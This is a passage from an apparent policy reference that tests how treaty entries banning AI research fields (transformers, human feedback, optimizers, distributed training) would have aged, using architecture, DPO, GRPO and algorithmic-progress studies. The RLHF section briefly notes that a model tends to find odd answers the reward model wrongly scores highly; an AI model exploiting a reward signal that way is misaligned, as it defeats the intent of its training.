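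The earlier versions might still have delayed Muon. Its design draws on a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who both also worked on Muon. The paper analysed Adam and Shampoo without their accumulated history of past gradients. A ban that stopped research on Shampoo for transformers in 2018 might have reduced interest in such an analysis. But the spectral descent papers of 2015, which were not about transformers, offered another route to the same idea.

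"Optimization methods" would have covered every optimizer in the table in all three years, including AdEMAMix. It would also have covered the CIFAR-10 experiment, the work on spectral descent, and the hospital statistician's regression.

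## Would entries naming the transformer or human feedback have lasted?

Optimizers may be an unfairly hard test for a narrow entry, because a developer can often replace an optimizer by changing a few lines of code. An architecture, the internal design of a model, is harder to replace. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) list the software and training methods tailored to transformers as a major obstacle to any rival design. An entry naming an architecture might therefore stay useful for longer. Post-training methods are easier to change, but in 2022 one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was so closely tied to the new chatbots that a drafter would almost certainly have included it.

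### How a model keeps track of earlier text

To predict the next token, a language model needs information from the text before it. A recurrent network keeps that information in a memory of fixed size, *h*, and updates it after each token *x*:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The work per token stays the same, so a text 100 times as long takes 100 times as much work. But training has to process the tokens one at a time, and the network has to fit a whole book into the same amount of memory as a sentence.

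Attention, the central component of the transformer, stores something for every token instead. The model computes three lists of numbers per token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query with all the keys so far to decide how much of each value to use. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, give the standard formula:

oₜ = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qₜ · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

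Here *j* runs over the tokens up to *t*, *d* is the length of each list, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The drawback is the number of comparisons, which is about 500,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for one of 100,000. The model also has to keep every key and value while it writes. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each key and each value, that is about 262,000 numbers per token, or 262 billion for a million tokens.

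A state-space model goes back to a memory of fixed size but updates it with multiplication and addition only:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

*A* sets how fast the memory fades, *B* sets how the new token enters it, and *C* sets what the model reads out. Because the update is simple, a computer can combine many steps and train the model on a whole passage in parallel. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in December 2023, *A*, *B* and *C* vary with the input, so the model can learn to keep a name in memory and let a filler word fade.

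| Design | Work for a text of *n* tokens | Memory while writing | Parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Grows with *n* | Fixed | No |
| Attention | Grows with *n*² | Grows with *n* | Yes |
| State-space model | Grows with *n* | Fixed | Yes |

### A 2016 entry on recurrent networks

In September 2016 Google began moving its translation service to a large recurrent network. If a drafter had asked experts that autumn which design mattered most for language, the drafter would probably have listed "recurrent neural networks".

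The entry would have lasted less than a year. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, which has no recurrence. They estimated that their larger translation model took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, roughly 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI treaty would begin to monitor training. Neither the entry nor the treaty's limits on computation would have stopped their work.

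A ban on recurrent networks might even have led to the transformer sooner. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent translation networks since 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" removed the recurrent part in 2017. The ban would have given every laboratory working on language a strong reason to try attention without recurrence.

The entry would then have covered almost none of the leading language models for several years, until recurrence came back into use. Dao and Gu write that state-space models "can therefore be viewed as types of recurrent neural networks". *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes most of the layers in its new model as recurrent. An official would have had good reason to remove the entry in 2020, but by 2025 the removal would have proved a mistake.

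### A 2022 entry on transformers

By 2022 nearly every large language model was a transformer, so "transformers" would have been the obvious entry. Developers have since changed attention a great deal without abandoning it. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values into a much smaller list of numbers. Other models compare each token with only some of the earlier ones. All of these models still look up stored pieces of earlier text, so few people would argue that the entry doesn't cover them.

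The harder cases are hybrids, which mix attention layers with layers that have a fixed memory. Jamba, from March 2024, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron models also combine Mamba with attention, according to *HySparse* (2026), while Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use a design called Gated DeltaNet or a variant of it.

Gated DeltaNet keeps a grid of numbers, *S*, as its memory. For each token it does the following:

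S ← αS

e = v − Sᵀk

S ← S + βkeᵀ

output = Sᵀq

The first line lets the old memory fade. The second looks up what the memory holds for the new key and subtracts it from the new value, and the third writes a fraction β of the difference to the memory. *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value from attention, but the model no longer stores them for each token.

The Qwen team tested this design against full attention by training three versions of a model on 480 billion tokens. The model had 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The version with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer averaged 53.81 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.87 for full attention. It scored higher on eight of the nine, including mathematics (53.98 compared with 49.40), and slightly lower on one coding test. A version that replaced the Gated DeltaNet layers with attention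 to only the latest 128 tokens averaged 51.15.

Each of these runs took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the MIRI treaty's threshold for monitoring training. If the list had named "transformers" and officials had read it strictly, the full-attention model would have been illegal, but not the better hybrid. The Qwen report contrasts the hybrid with "the Transformer", and a defence lawyer could quote that phrase to support the strict reading.

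The Chinese company MiniMax, however, used hybrids in two 2025 models, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains that the earlier hybrids seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale did clearly worse on problems that need several linked steps of reasoning. The software for the newer layers was also less mature. In a post about the decision, MiniMax (2025) wrote that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention.

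MiniMax's experience weakens the Qwen result somewhat, because three of the tests that had failed to reveal the problem to MiniMax were also among Qwen's nine. But MiniMax had used an older and simpler kind of fixed-memory layer, and Qwen went on to use its hybrid in a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which it probably would not have done if the hybrid reasoned badly.

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, catalogues 59 releases from 14 families of models. None of the six releases from 2022 and 2023 has layers with a fixed memory. Six of the 25 classifiable releases from 2024 and 2025 do, as do nine of the 27 from 2026. The survey's own count of hybrids is higher, at 9 for 2024 and 2025 and 17 for 2026, because it includes models that mix two kinds of attention. The catalogue is a selection of publicly documented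 models, so the proportions are rough, and the designs of most closed models are unknown.

The survey also lists eleven of the best open models in September 2026. The table shows how the two entries would have applied to them.

| Open models | Design | "Recurrent networks" | "Transformers", if every such layer must use attention | "Transformers", if one attention layer is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
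| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, K2-Horizon, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, MiniMax-M3 | Attention only | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About three recurrent layers per attention layer | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |

On the strict reading, five of the eleven models fall outside the entry. One is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model when it came out in July. Moonshot AI reports on its product site (Kimi, 2026) that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computation into capability. That figure reflects changes to the data, the training and other parts of the model as well as the new layers, so it doesn't measure the gain from using layers the entry doesn't cover.

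On the generous reading, the entry covers all eleven, along with every other release in the survey whose design is public. An entry that said "language models with at least one attention layer" would have worked from 2022 to September 2026, and the same entry written in 2017 would have worked for nine years.

### What developers would have done under a ban

That long record comes from a world in which nobody had a reason to avoid the attention mechanism. Under a ban, laboratories would have tried to build models without it, and the early results would have encouraged them.

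Dao and Gu compared the designs in small models with 350 million parameters and 48 layers, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The transformer scored 8.68 and Mamba-2, their improved state-space model with no attention, scored 8.60. A mix of the two, with attention in six of the 48 layers, scored best at 8.26. With 2.7 billion parameters, the transformer and Mamba-2 were again about equal. That test took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP per model, so the treaty's authorities would not have been monitoring it.

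Speed would have been another attraction. Mamba-2's core calculation became faster than a highly optimized version of attention at around 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that such layers start to run faster at about 8,000 tokens, which is still short by current standards.

Larger models probably would have lost more by dropping attention. All the developers in the survey kept some, even though full attention is expensive and they had a strong commercial reason to remove it. The Qwen team explains that a fixed-size memory cannot exactly reproduce the retrieval of individual tokens. If a user pastes in a long contract and asks for the figure in clause 212, an attention layer can go back to that clause, whereas a recurrent layer has only what it kept in memory. A ban on attention would therefore have slowed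 developers down, but nobody has published a comparison at a large enough scale to show by how much.

Entries narrower than "transformers" would have aged faster. Suppose a drafter had responded to Qwen3-Next in September 2025 by adding "Gated DeltaNet" to the list. The next month, Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces Gated DeltaNet's single fading rate for each memory grid with a separate rate for each row. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that when another developer switched from Gated DeltaNet to Moonshot's version in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A developer could have escaped the entry by making the same switch and ended up with a better model.

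### When two names describe one calculation

Dao and Gu's main result causes a different difficulty. They proved that a class of state-space models and a form of attention compute the same function. Suppose that the fading term *A* is a single number *a* for each token, multiplying the whole memory equally. Starting from an empty memory, three steps of the state-space model give

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = a₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

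h₃ = a₃a₂B₁x₁ + a₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

and the output after the third token is

y₃ = (C₃ · B₁)a₃a₂x₁ + (C₃ · B₂)a₃x₂ + (C₃ · B₃)x₃

This is attention without the softmax, where *C* is the query, *B* is the key and *x* is the value. The model compares the current query with each earlier key, shrinks the result according to how much has faded since, and adds up the values weighted by these results.

For example, suppose the memory is one number and, over three steps, *a* is always ½, *B* is 2, 1 and 1, and *x* is 4, 2 and 1, with C₃ equal to 3. The recurrent calculation gives memories of 8, then 4 + 2 = 6, then 3 + 1 = 4, and an output of 3 × 4 = 12. The attention calculation gives the same output, (3 × 2 × ¼ × 4) + (3 × 1 × ½ × 2) + (3 × 1 × 1) = 6 + 3 + 3 = 12.

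Dao and Gu stress the difference between a function and an algorithm, which is a procedure for calculating it. An entry that names "attention" could refer to either. If it means the procedure, a company can run the same layer as a recurrence and truthfully say that its code never compares one token with another. If it means the function, the entry covers the company either way, but it also covers anyone who arrived at the same function from the state-space side and never thought of it as attention. Researchers already blur the line between recurrence and attention. The Kronecker paper calls Gated DeltaNet and its relatives "recurrent linear attention architectures", so an official could classify them as either.

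Shampoo and Muon matched only in simplified versions that nobody uses on large models. Dao and Gu's equivalence, by contrast, applies to the central calculation of Mamba-2, which NVIDIA has used in released models.

Dao and Gu note that their result covers only certain kinds of attention, and the softmax attention in ordinary transformers is not one of them. A company that trains a standard transformer therefore could not defend itself by calling it a state-space model. The match also requires *A* to be a single number, which rules out the original Mamba because different parts of its memory fade at different rates. A drafter could add "and any method that computes the same function" to the entry, which would stop a company from relabelling Mamba-2 but not from altering it slightly.

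A technique-level entry naming "state-space models" would cover a good deal of work in navigation and economics, because engineers used the term long before anyone applied it to language. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960 and estimates the position of an aircraft or ship from noisy measurements, uses a state-space model with nearly the same equations as the language versions.

### What "neural network architectures" would have covered

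A field-level entry on "neural network architectures", drafted in 2016, would have covered the transformer, Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and every other design described here. Nobody would have had to decide whether a hybrid counts as a transformer.

A ban on new architectures would also have stopped a great deal of work unrelated to language or general-purpose AI. In 2015 researchers in Germany published U-Net, a design that outlines cells and organs in medical images, and hospital research groups have been adapting it ever since. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, depended on a new architecture, as did several AI systems that now forecast the weather.

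Even a narrow entry would have covered some harmless work. An entry for "transformers" might have covered AlphaFold 2, which relies heavily on attention, but one for "language models with at least one attention layer" would not have, unless someone argued that a protein sequence is a language. Adding "language models" to the entry would therefore have exempted a lot of harmless work while still covering the designs that mattered most.

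### Training on human preferences

A language model that has only been pretrained may continue a question rather than answer it. Asked for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn such models into assistants. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

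The method has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73 percent.

In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise this quantity on average:

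r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀ the probability before this stage began. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Without it, the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

OpenAI made the adjustments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method it had published in 2017. For each token, PPO maximizes

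min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the new version of the model divided by its probability under the old one. *A*, the advantage, is how much better the answer did than expected. With ε at 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely in one update, which keeps training steady. To know what to expect, PPO trains a further network, the value model.

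### Human feedback without reinforcement learning

In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same human comparisons but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began with a known result. The model that does best on the quantity RLHF tries to raise is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant for each question that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is impractical to calculate, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

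r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers are to the same question, so Z(x) cancels out:

P(A over B) = σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

Developers can now train the language model directly to predict which answer people chose, using the loss −log P. This is ordinary classification, the same kind of training used for spam filters.

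Suppose β is 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the difference inside σ becomes log 4. The predicted chance rises to 80 percent and the loss falls to 0.22.

In the Stanford group's tests on summarizing Reddit posts, a DPO model's summaries beat the human-written reference about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. The models were small, but Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models the following year.

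A 2022 entry on "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would have been hard to apply to DPO, which appeared within about a year. A prosecutor could argue that DPO has the same goal, uses the same data, and in theory produces the same model. The defence would reply that the entry names reinforcement learning and DPO uses none. Under the rule of lenity, the defence would probably win.

### Reinforcement learning without human feedback

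The more serious gap in an entry naming human feedback is that it would miss training on some tasks where a computer can check the answers without human feedback. A program can compare the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which suits this kind of training well.

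GRPO is a simplified version of PPO. Wang and Kantarcioglu explain that a language model usually receives a reward only at the end of its answer, which makes it hard to train a value model to judge the tokens along the way. GRPO does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

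Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO and a penalty for drifting. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

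DeepSeek applied this to its large model DeepSeek-V3 in January 2025. The experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, using automatic checks of its answers and their format instead of human examples. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. When it answered each question 64 times and gave the most common result, it reached 86.7 percent. During training, it also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Models that work this way became known as reasoning models. OpenAI had released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and reported that it scored 74 percent on the same examination, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o.

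The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero added less than 4 percent to the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek later put this stage at about 101,000 hours of chip time, and Wang and Kantarcioglu give 2.788 million hours for training DeepSeek-V3.

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. A group at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models with only pretraining could solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions when given many attempts at each. On that view, the training mainly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The distinction would matter little to the drafters of a treaty, since someone who wants to use a dangerous ability generally needs it to work the first time.

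An entry on "reinforcement learning from human feedback" would not have covered R1-Zero. It would have covered part of the work on R1, the polished model that DeepSeek released to the public, because the last stage of R1's training used preference-based reward models to make the answers more helpful and less harmful. It would not have covered the training that developed R1's reasoning.

### Broader entries for post-training

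The US Commerce Department's 2018 list of AI technologies included "reinforcement learning", which is a field-level entry. The table compares it with the narrow entry and with an entry covering all of post-training.

| Method | "Reinforcement learning from human feedback" | "Reinforcement learning" | "Post-training methods" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | Covered | Covered | Covered |
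| DPO | Probably not | Probably not | Covered |
| GRPO with checked answers | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training a model on another model's reasoning | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last row matters because of another DeepSeek experiment. The company used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller models to imitate them, without any reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics examination, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent. A ban on reinforcement learning would have prevented the first reasoning models if everyone had obeyed it, but once one such model was available, other developers could have copied its ability legally.

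A 2018 ban on reinforcement learning would have covered the method behind the reasoning models about six years early, the best result of any entry in this comparison. It would also have ended most research on robots that learn to walk or grasp by trial and error, and outlawed a 2022 project in which DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used reinforcement learning to control the superheated gas in an experimental fusion reactor.

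An entry for "post-training methods" would not have covered the robots or the reactor. Its main drawback is that it could hinder safety work. Developers use preference training to make models refuse requests for help with weapons, and the 2017 paper that established the approach was written by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI systems to follow human intentions better. Companies would still be running existing models under a treaty that froze capabilities for decades. If someone discovered a new way to trick those models into giving dangerous answers, research on training the flaw away could be prohibited.

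A narrower entry, such as "proximal policy optimization (PPO) and its variants" written in 2017, would have lasted surprisingly well. It would have covered OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022. It would also have covered DeepSeek's reasoning models in 2025, which were trained with GRPO, a method Wang and Kantarcioglu describe as a variant of PPO. The source of the reward changed from people to automatic checks, but the clipped update rule remained. A drafter in 2022 would have had little reason to expect this, because human feedback looked like the new and important part.

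However, the PPO entry would have been easy to avoid. In 2024, researchers at Cohere found that methods based on REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm from 1992, did better than PPO at training language models on human preferences. Developers kept using PPO and similar algorithms partly because they already had the software, and a ban would have given them a reason to look at the older method sooner.

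## How many of the innovations inside real frontier models would each kind of entry have caught?

Most of the methods inside a large model are not famous like Muon, the transformer and human feedback, so a test that uses only famous methods could mislead. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to find out how much computation it takes to develop such methods. The catalogue can also be used to count how many of these innovations a given entry would have covered.

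### Barnett's catalogue

Both models were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers explained the training in detail. Barnett included only methods that the developers had used, or had cited as inspiration, in these models and the three earlier ones that led to them. Barnett then added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each method.

| Category | Number | Examples |
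|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | The transformer; rotary embeddings, which tell a model how far apart two tokens are |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Removing repeated lines from web text |
| Efficiencies | 7 | FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention; storing numbers in 8 bits |
| Scaling laws | 2 | The Chinchilla rule for choosing between a larger model and more training data |
| Scaling training | 9 | Ways of dividing one model among many chips |
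| Training | 6 | AdamW; predicting several tokens at once |

The catalogue lists two methods twice because DeepSeek did its own work on them, so it contains 34 distinct methods. It leaves out post-training, and therefore the methods behind the reasoning models. It also leaves out anything closed laboratories invented but kept secret. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model.

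Barnett's figures suggest that inspectors would have noticed little of this research. Two thirds of the innovations each took less than 10²² FLOP in total, so the MIRI treaty's authorities would not have monitored any of the training runs behind them. None took as much as 10²⁴ FLOP. The true totals were higher, since papers rarely report failed experiments, but researchers with less computation could also have used it more carefully.

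An inspector who counts chips has a better chance of finding research on distributed training than research on architectures. Six of the innovations used more than three times the computing power of 16 H100s, the size at which the treaty would start to monitor a cluster. All six are ways of spreading work over many chips. Four of them needed almost no FLOP, because the researchers only had to run the code briefly to measure its speed. The transformer's inventors, by contrast, trained each model on one machine with eight chips.

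The experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow research.

### Scoring some sample entries

Barnett did not score any entries, so the counts below are based on our own reading of the catalogue. Another reader could reasonably put several of them higher or lower.

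| Entry | Narrower reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Second-order optimizers for transformers" | 0 | 0 |
| "Optimization methods" | 1 | 8 |
| "Transformer architecture research" | 7 | 12 |
| "Distributed training" | 8 | 10 |
| "Methods that lower the computation needed for a given capability" | 14 | 32 |
| The fields named in the book's treaty | 28 | 36 |

The second-order entry catches nothing because the only optimizer in the catalogue is AdamW, which does not use curvature. Shampoo, a second-order optimizer, had been available for six years by 2024, but neither developer appears to have used it.

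If "optimization methods" means research on optimizers, it also covers only AdamW. A broader reading adds the other five training methods and the two scaling laws, which are used to find the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss. Programmers also use "optimization" for anything that makes code run faster. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses "optimizations" for a category that includes FlashAttention, low-precision numbers and dividing work among chips. That sense would add 16 innovations, for a total of 24. Inside an AI laboratory, the phrase could therefore mean 1, 8 or 24 of the 36 projects, although it looked fairly clear when the question was whether it covered a hospital statistician.

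Barnett lists eight innovations under architecture, but only seven count, because one is the transformer and nobody could have written an entry about transformers before they existed. The broader reading adds two faster ways of calculating attention, the two listings for predicting several tokens at once, and a way of sharing work evenly among a model's sub-networks.

"Distributed training" covers most of the nine methods for scaling training. ZeRO-Offload, which moves data into a computer's ordinary memory so that a single chip can train a larger model, is the doubtful one. The broader reading includes it, along with one method that Barnett lists under efficiencies. If "distributed" meant spread over many sites, as in the treaties' clauses on decentralized training, the entry would probably catch none of these methods.

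The effect-based entry would have caught about 14 of the innovations if "computation" means only FLOP, and 32 if it also covers time, memory or money. The four it would have missed under either definition are a software package for tokenizers, a change that helps models handle longer texts, and two listings for a method that teaches models to fill in missing text.

The list of methods in the book's treaty does best. Its fields cover 28 of the 36 innovations. It omits scaling laws, low-precision numbers and faster code for individual chips, but officials could add the other eight innovations because the list is open-ended.

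### When the title misleads

ZeRO, short for Zero Redundancy Optimizer, divides the contents of training memory among chips, but leaves the changes to the parameters the same as AdamW would make. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its slope and its running averages. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, twice what an H100 holds. In the simplest way of using many chips, each chip keeps a full copy. With ZeRO, each of 64 chips stores only 2.5 gigabytes, plus some working space. An official who searched titles for "optimizer" would wrongly flag ZeRO under a ban on new optimizers, and could miss it under a ban on distributed training.

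Warp specialization is harder for any list to catch. A graphics chip runs its instructions in groups of 32 threads called warps, and this technique gives the warps different jobs, so that some fetch data while others calculate. DeepSeek used it in training V3 and cited a 2014 paper that describes a compiler for simulating the chemistry of combustion. No sensible entry about AI would have covered that paper. The two highest counts in the table include the technique only because its use in AI is now known.

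FlashAttention is also one of 13 innovations that do the same mathematics faster or on more chips. Whether an entry should cover them depends on what the drafter is worried about. FlashAttention barely changes the number of FLOP, but when Sanderson and colleagues added it to their larger test model, training time fell from 484 minutes to 320. A developer trying to stay under a limit on FLOP therefore gains almost nothing from it, but someone hiding a training run on a few unregistered chips gains a lot, because the run finishes a third sooner.

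Savings of this kind eventually run out because, as Byrnes points out, a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. From 2024 to 2026, improvements that did not reduce FLOP made training only about 1.1 times as fast, though the starting code was already efficient. Gundlach thinks such work matters mainly because it makes much larger models possible.

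### Which innovations mattered most

A simple count of innovations gives the transformer the same weight as a tokenizer package. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much individual innovations contributed to that progress between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older or alternative one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Rotary embeddings had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.44 over the 2017 method. A newer activation function, the small formula applied inside each layer, had a gain of 1.17. Adam had a gain of 1.67 over plain gradient descent with momentum. AdamW, the one innovation that "optimization methods" clearly catches, performed about the same as Adam in this test.

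The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes to the early transformer predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but making all four together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The researchers suspect that removing one part from a modern design does extra damage because the other parts no longer fit. Adding up the published benefits of everything an entry covers would therefore exaggerate how much progress the entry could have stopped.

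The larger gains were scale-dependent, meaning that they grew with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time, at a range of small sizes. They fitted these curves, where *C* is the training computation in FLOP:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)

early transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 C^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with *C*:

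ratio ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

The ratio is about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 60 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' figure for 2023 budgets, these rounded constants give a ratio of about 1,400, while the researchers report about 1,300.

Gundlach and colleagues divide that 1,300 into two parts, because developers probably didn't use transformers as well as they could have at first. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional computation to train larger models. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, their rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase data much faster, and its formula gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens for the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, that switching to the second rule gave a 3.7-fold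 gain at 2023 budgets. That leaves a factor of 352 for the original move from LSTMs to transformers. They could not check which rule each developer had followed.

The rest of their reconstruction is small. They took a factor of 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, which split parts of a model into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The other changes add about 1.3. Multiplying everything together gives 3,360. Since the factors multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

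transformer: log 352 / log 3,360 = 72 percent

Chinchilla rule: log 3.7 / log 3,360 = 16 percent

These two changes therefore account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain.

### Counting and weighting give different rankings

The next table applies those shares to the sample entries and adds "neural network architectures". The shares are again this reference's own calculation, which attributes the full gain from mixture-of-experts designs to the one such design in Barnett's catalogue.

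| Entry | Innovations caught, of 36 | Share of the 3,360-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Methods that lower the computation needed", in FLOP | 14 | 100% |
| "Neural network architectures" | 8 | 84% |
| "Optimization methods", broader reading | 8 | 16% |
| "Transformer architecture research" | 7 | 12% |
| "Distributed training" | 8 to 10 | 0% |
| "Optimization methods", narrower reading | 1 | About 0% |
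| "Second-order optimizers for transformers" | 0 | 0% |

The two architecture entries differ only in whether they catch the transformer. Catching it raises the share of the gain covered from 12 percent to 84 percent. The "distributed training" entry catches at least as many innovations as either of them but covers none of the gain. The effect-based entry covers 100 percent by definition, because the gain consists entirely of saved FLOP.

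The zero for distributed training may understate the field's importance. Without ways to divide a model among thousands of chips, nobody could have trained models large enough for the transformer to show its full advantage. Patel and Han make a similar point about their own results, arguing that the main value of better models may have been to make larger amounts of computation usable at all. A ban on distributed training in 2018 might have held back progress more than a ban on any other field in the table. But it would have done so mostly by limiting the size of training runs, which a cap does directly.

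### The dispute over the totals

The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to 10²² FLOP greatly magnifies a small error in the slope of either curve. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticized an earlier version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The two big changes still made up most of the gain across the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the ranking of entries is less uncertain than the total.

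Other researchers attribute less of the progress to the transformer. Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain over about the same period, put the transformer's part at 7.2-fold, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20 percent of their total on a logarithmic scale. Their method assumed the same advantage for transformers throughout and could not identify most other innovations, so it leaves most of the progress unexplained. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold from early translation models. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the compute budgets of 2017 is somewhat higher, at about 77-fold. Ho and colleagues' 7.2-fold is for budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain far larger than 77-fold, so the two results conflict.

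The 22,000-fold total may be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that firms with the most data also tend to have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two in historical records. Experiments that keep the methods fixed suggest that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine.

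The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may be larger than the factor of 2 used here. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with scale. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the share for "transformer architecture research" from 12 percent to about 24 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues left data out of the total because the estimates were so uncertain, and it is probably the largest omission. Patel and Han found that training on better data helped each year's model about equally. If that is true of larger models, a laboratory that obeyed a ban on all architecture and optimizer research could still have gained nearly the full benefit of better data. Only the effect-based entry in the last table would have stopped it.

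### What scale-dependent gains mean for a list

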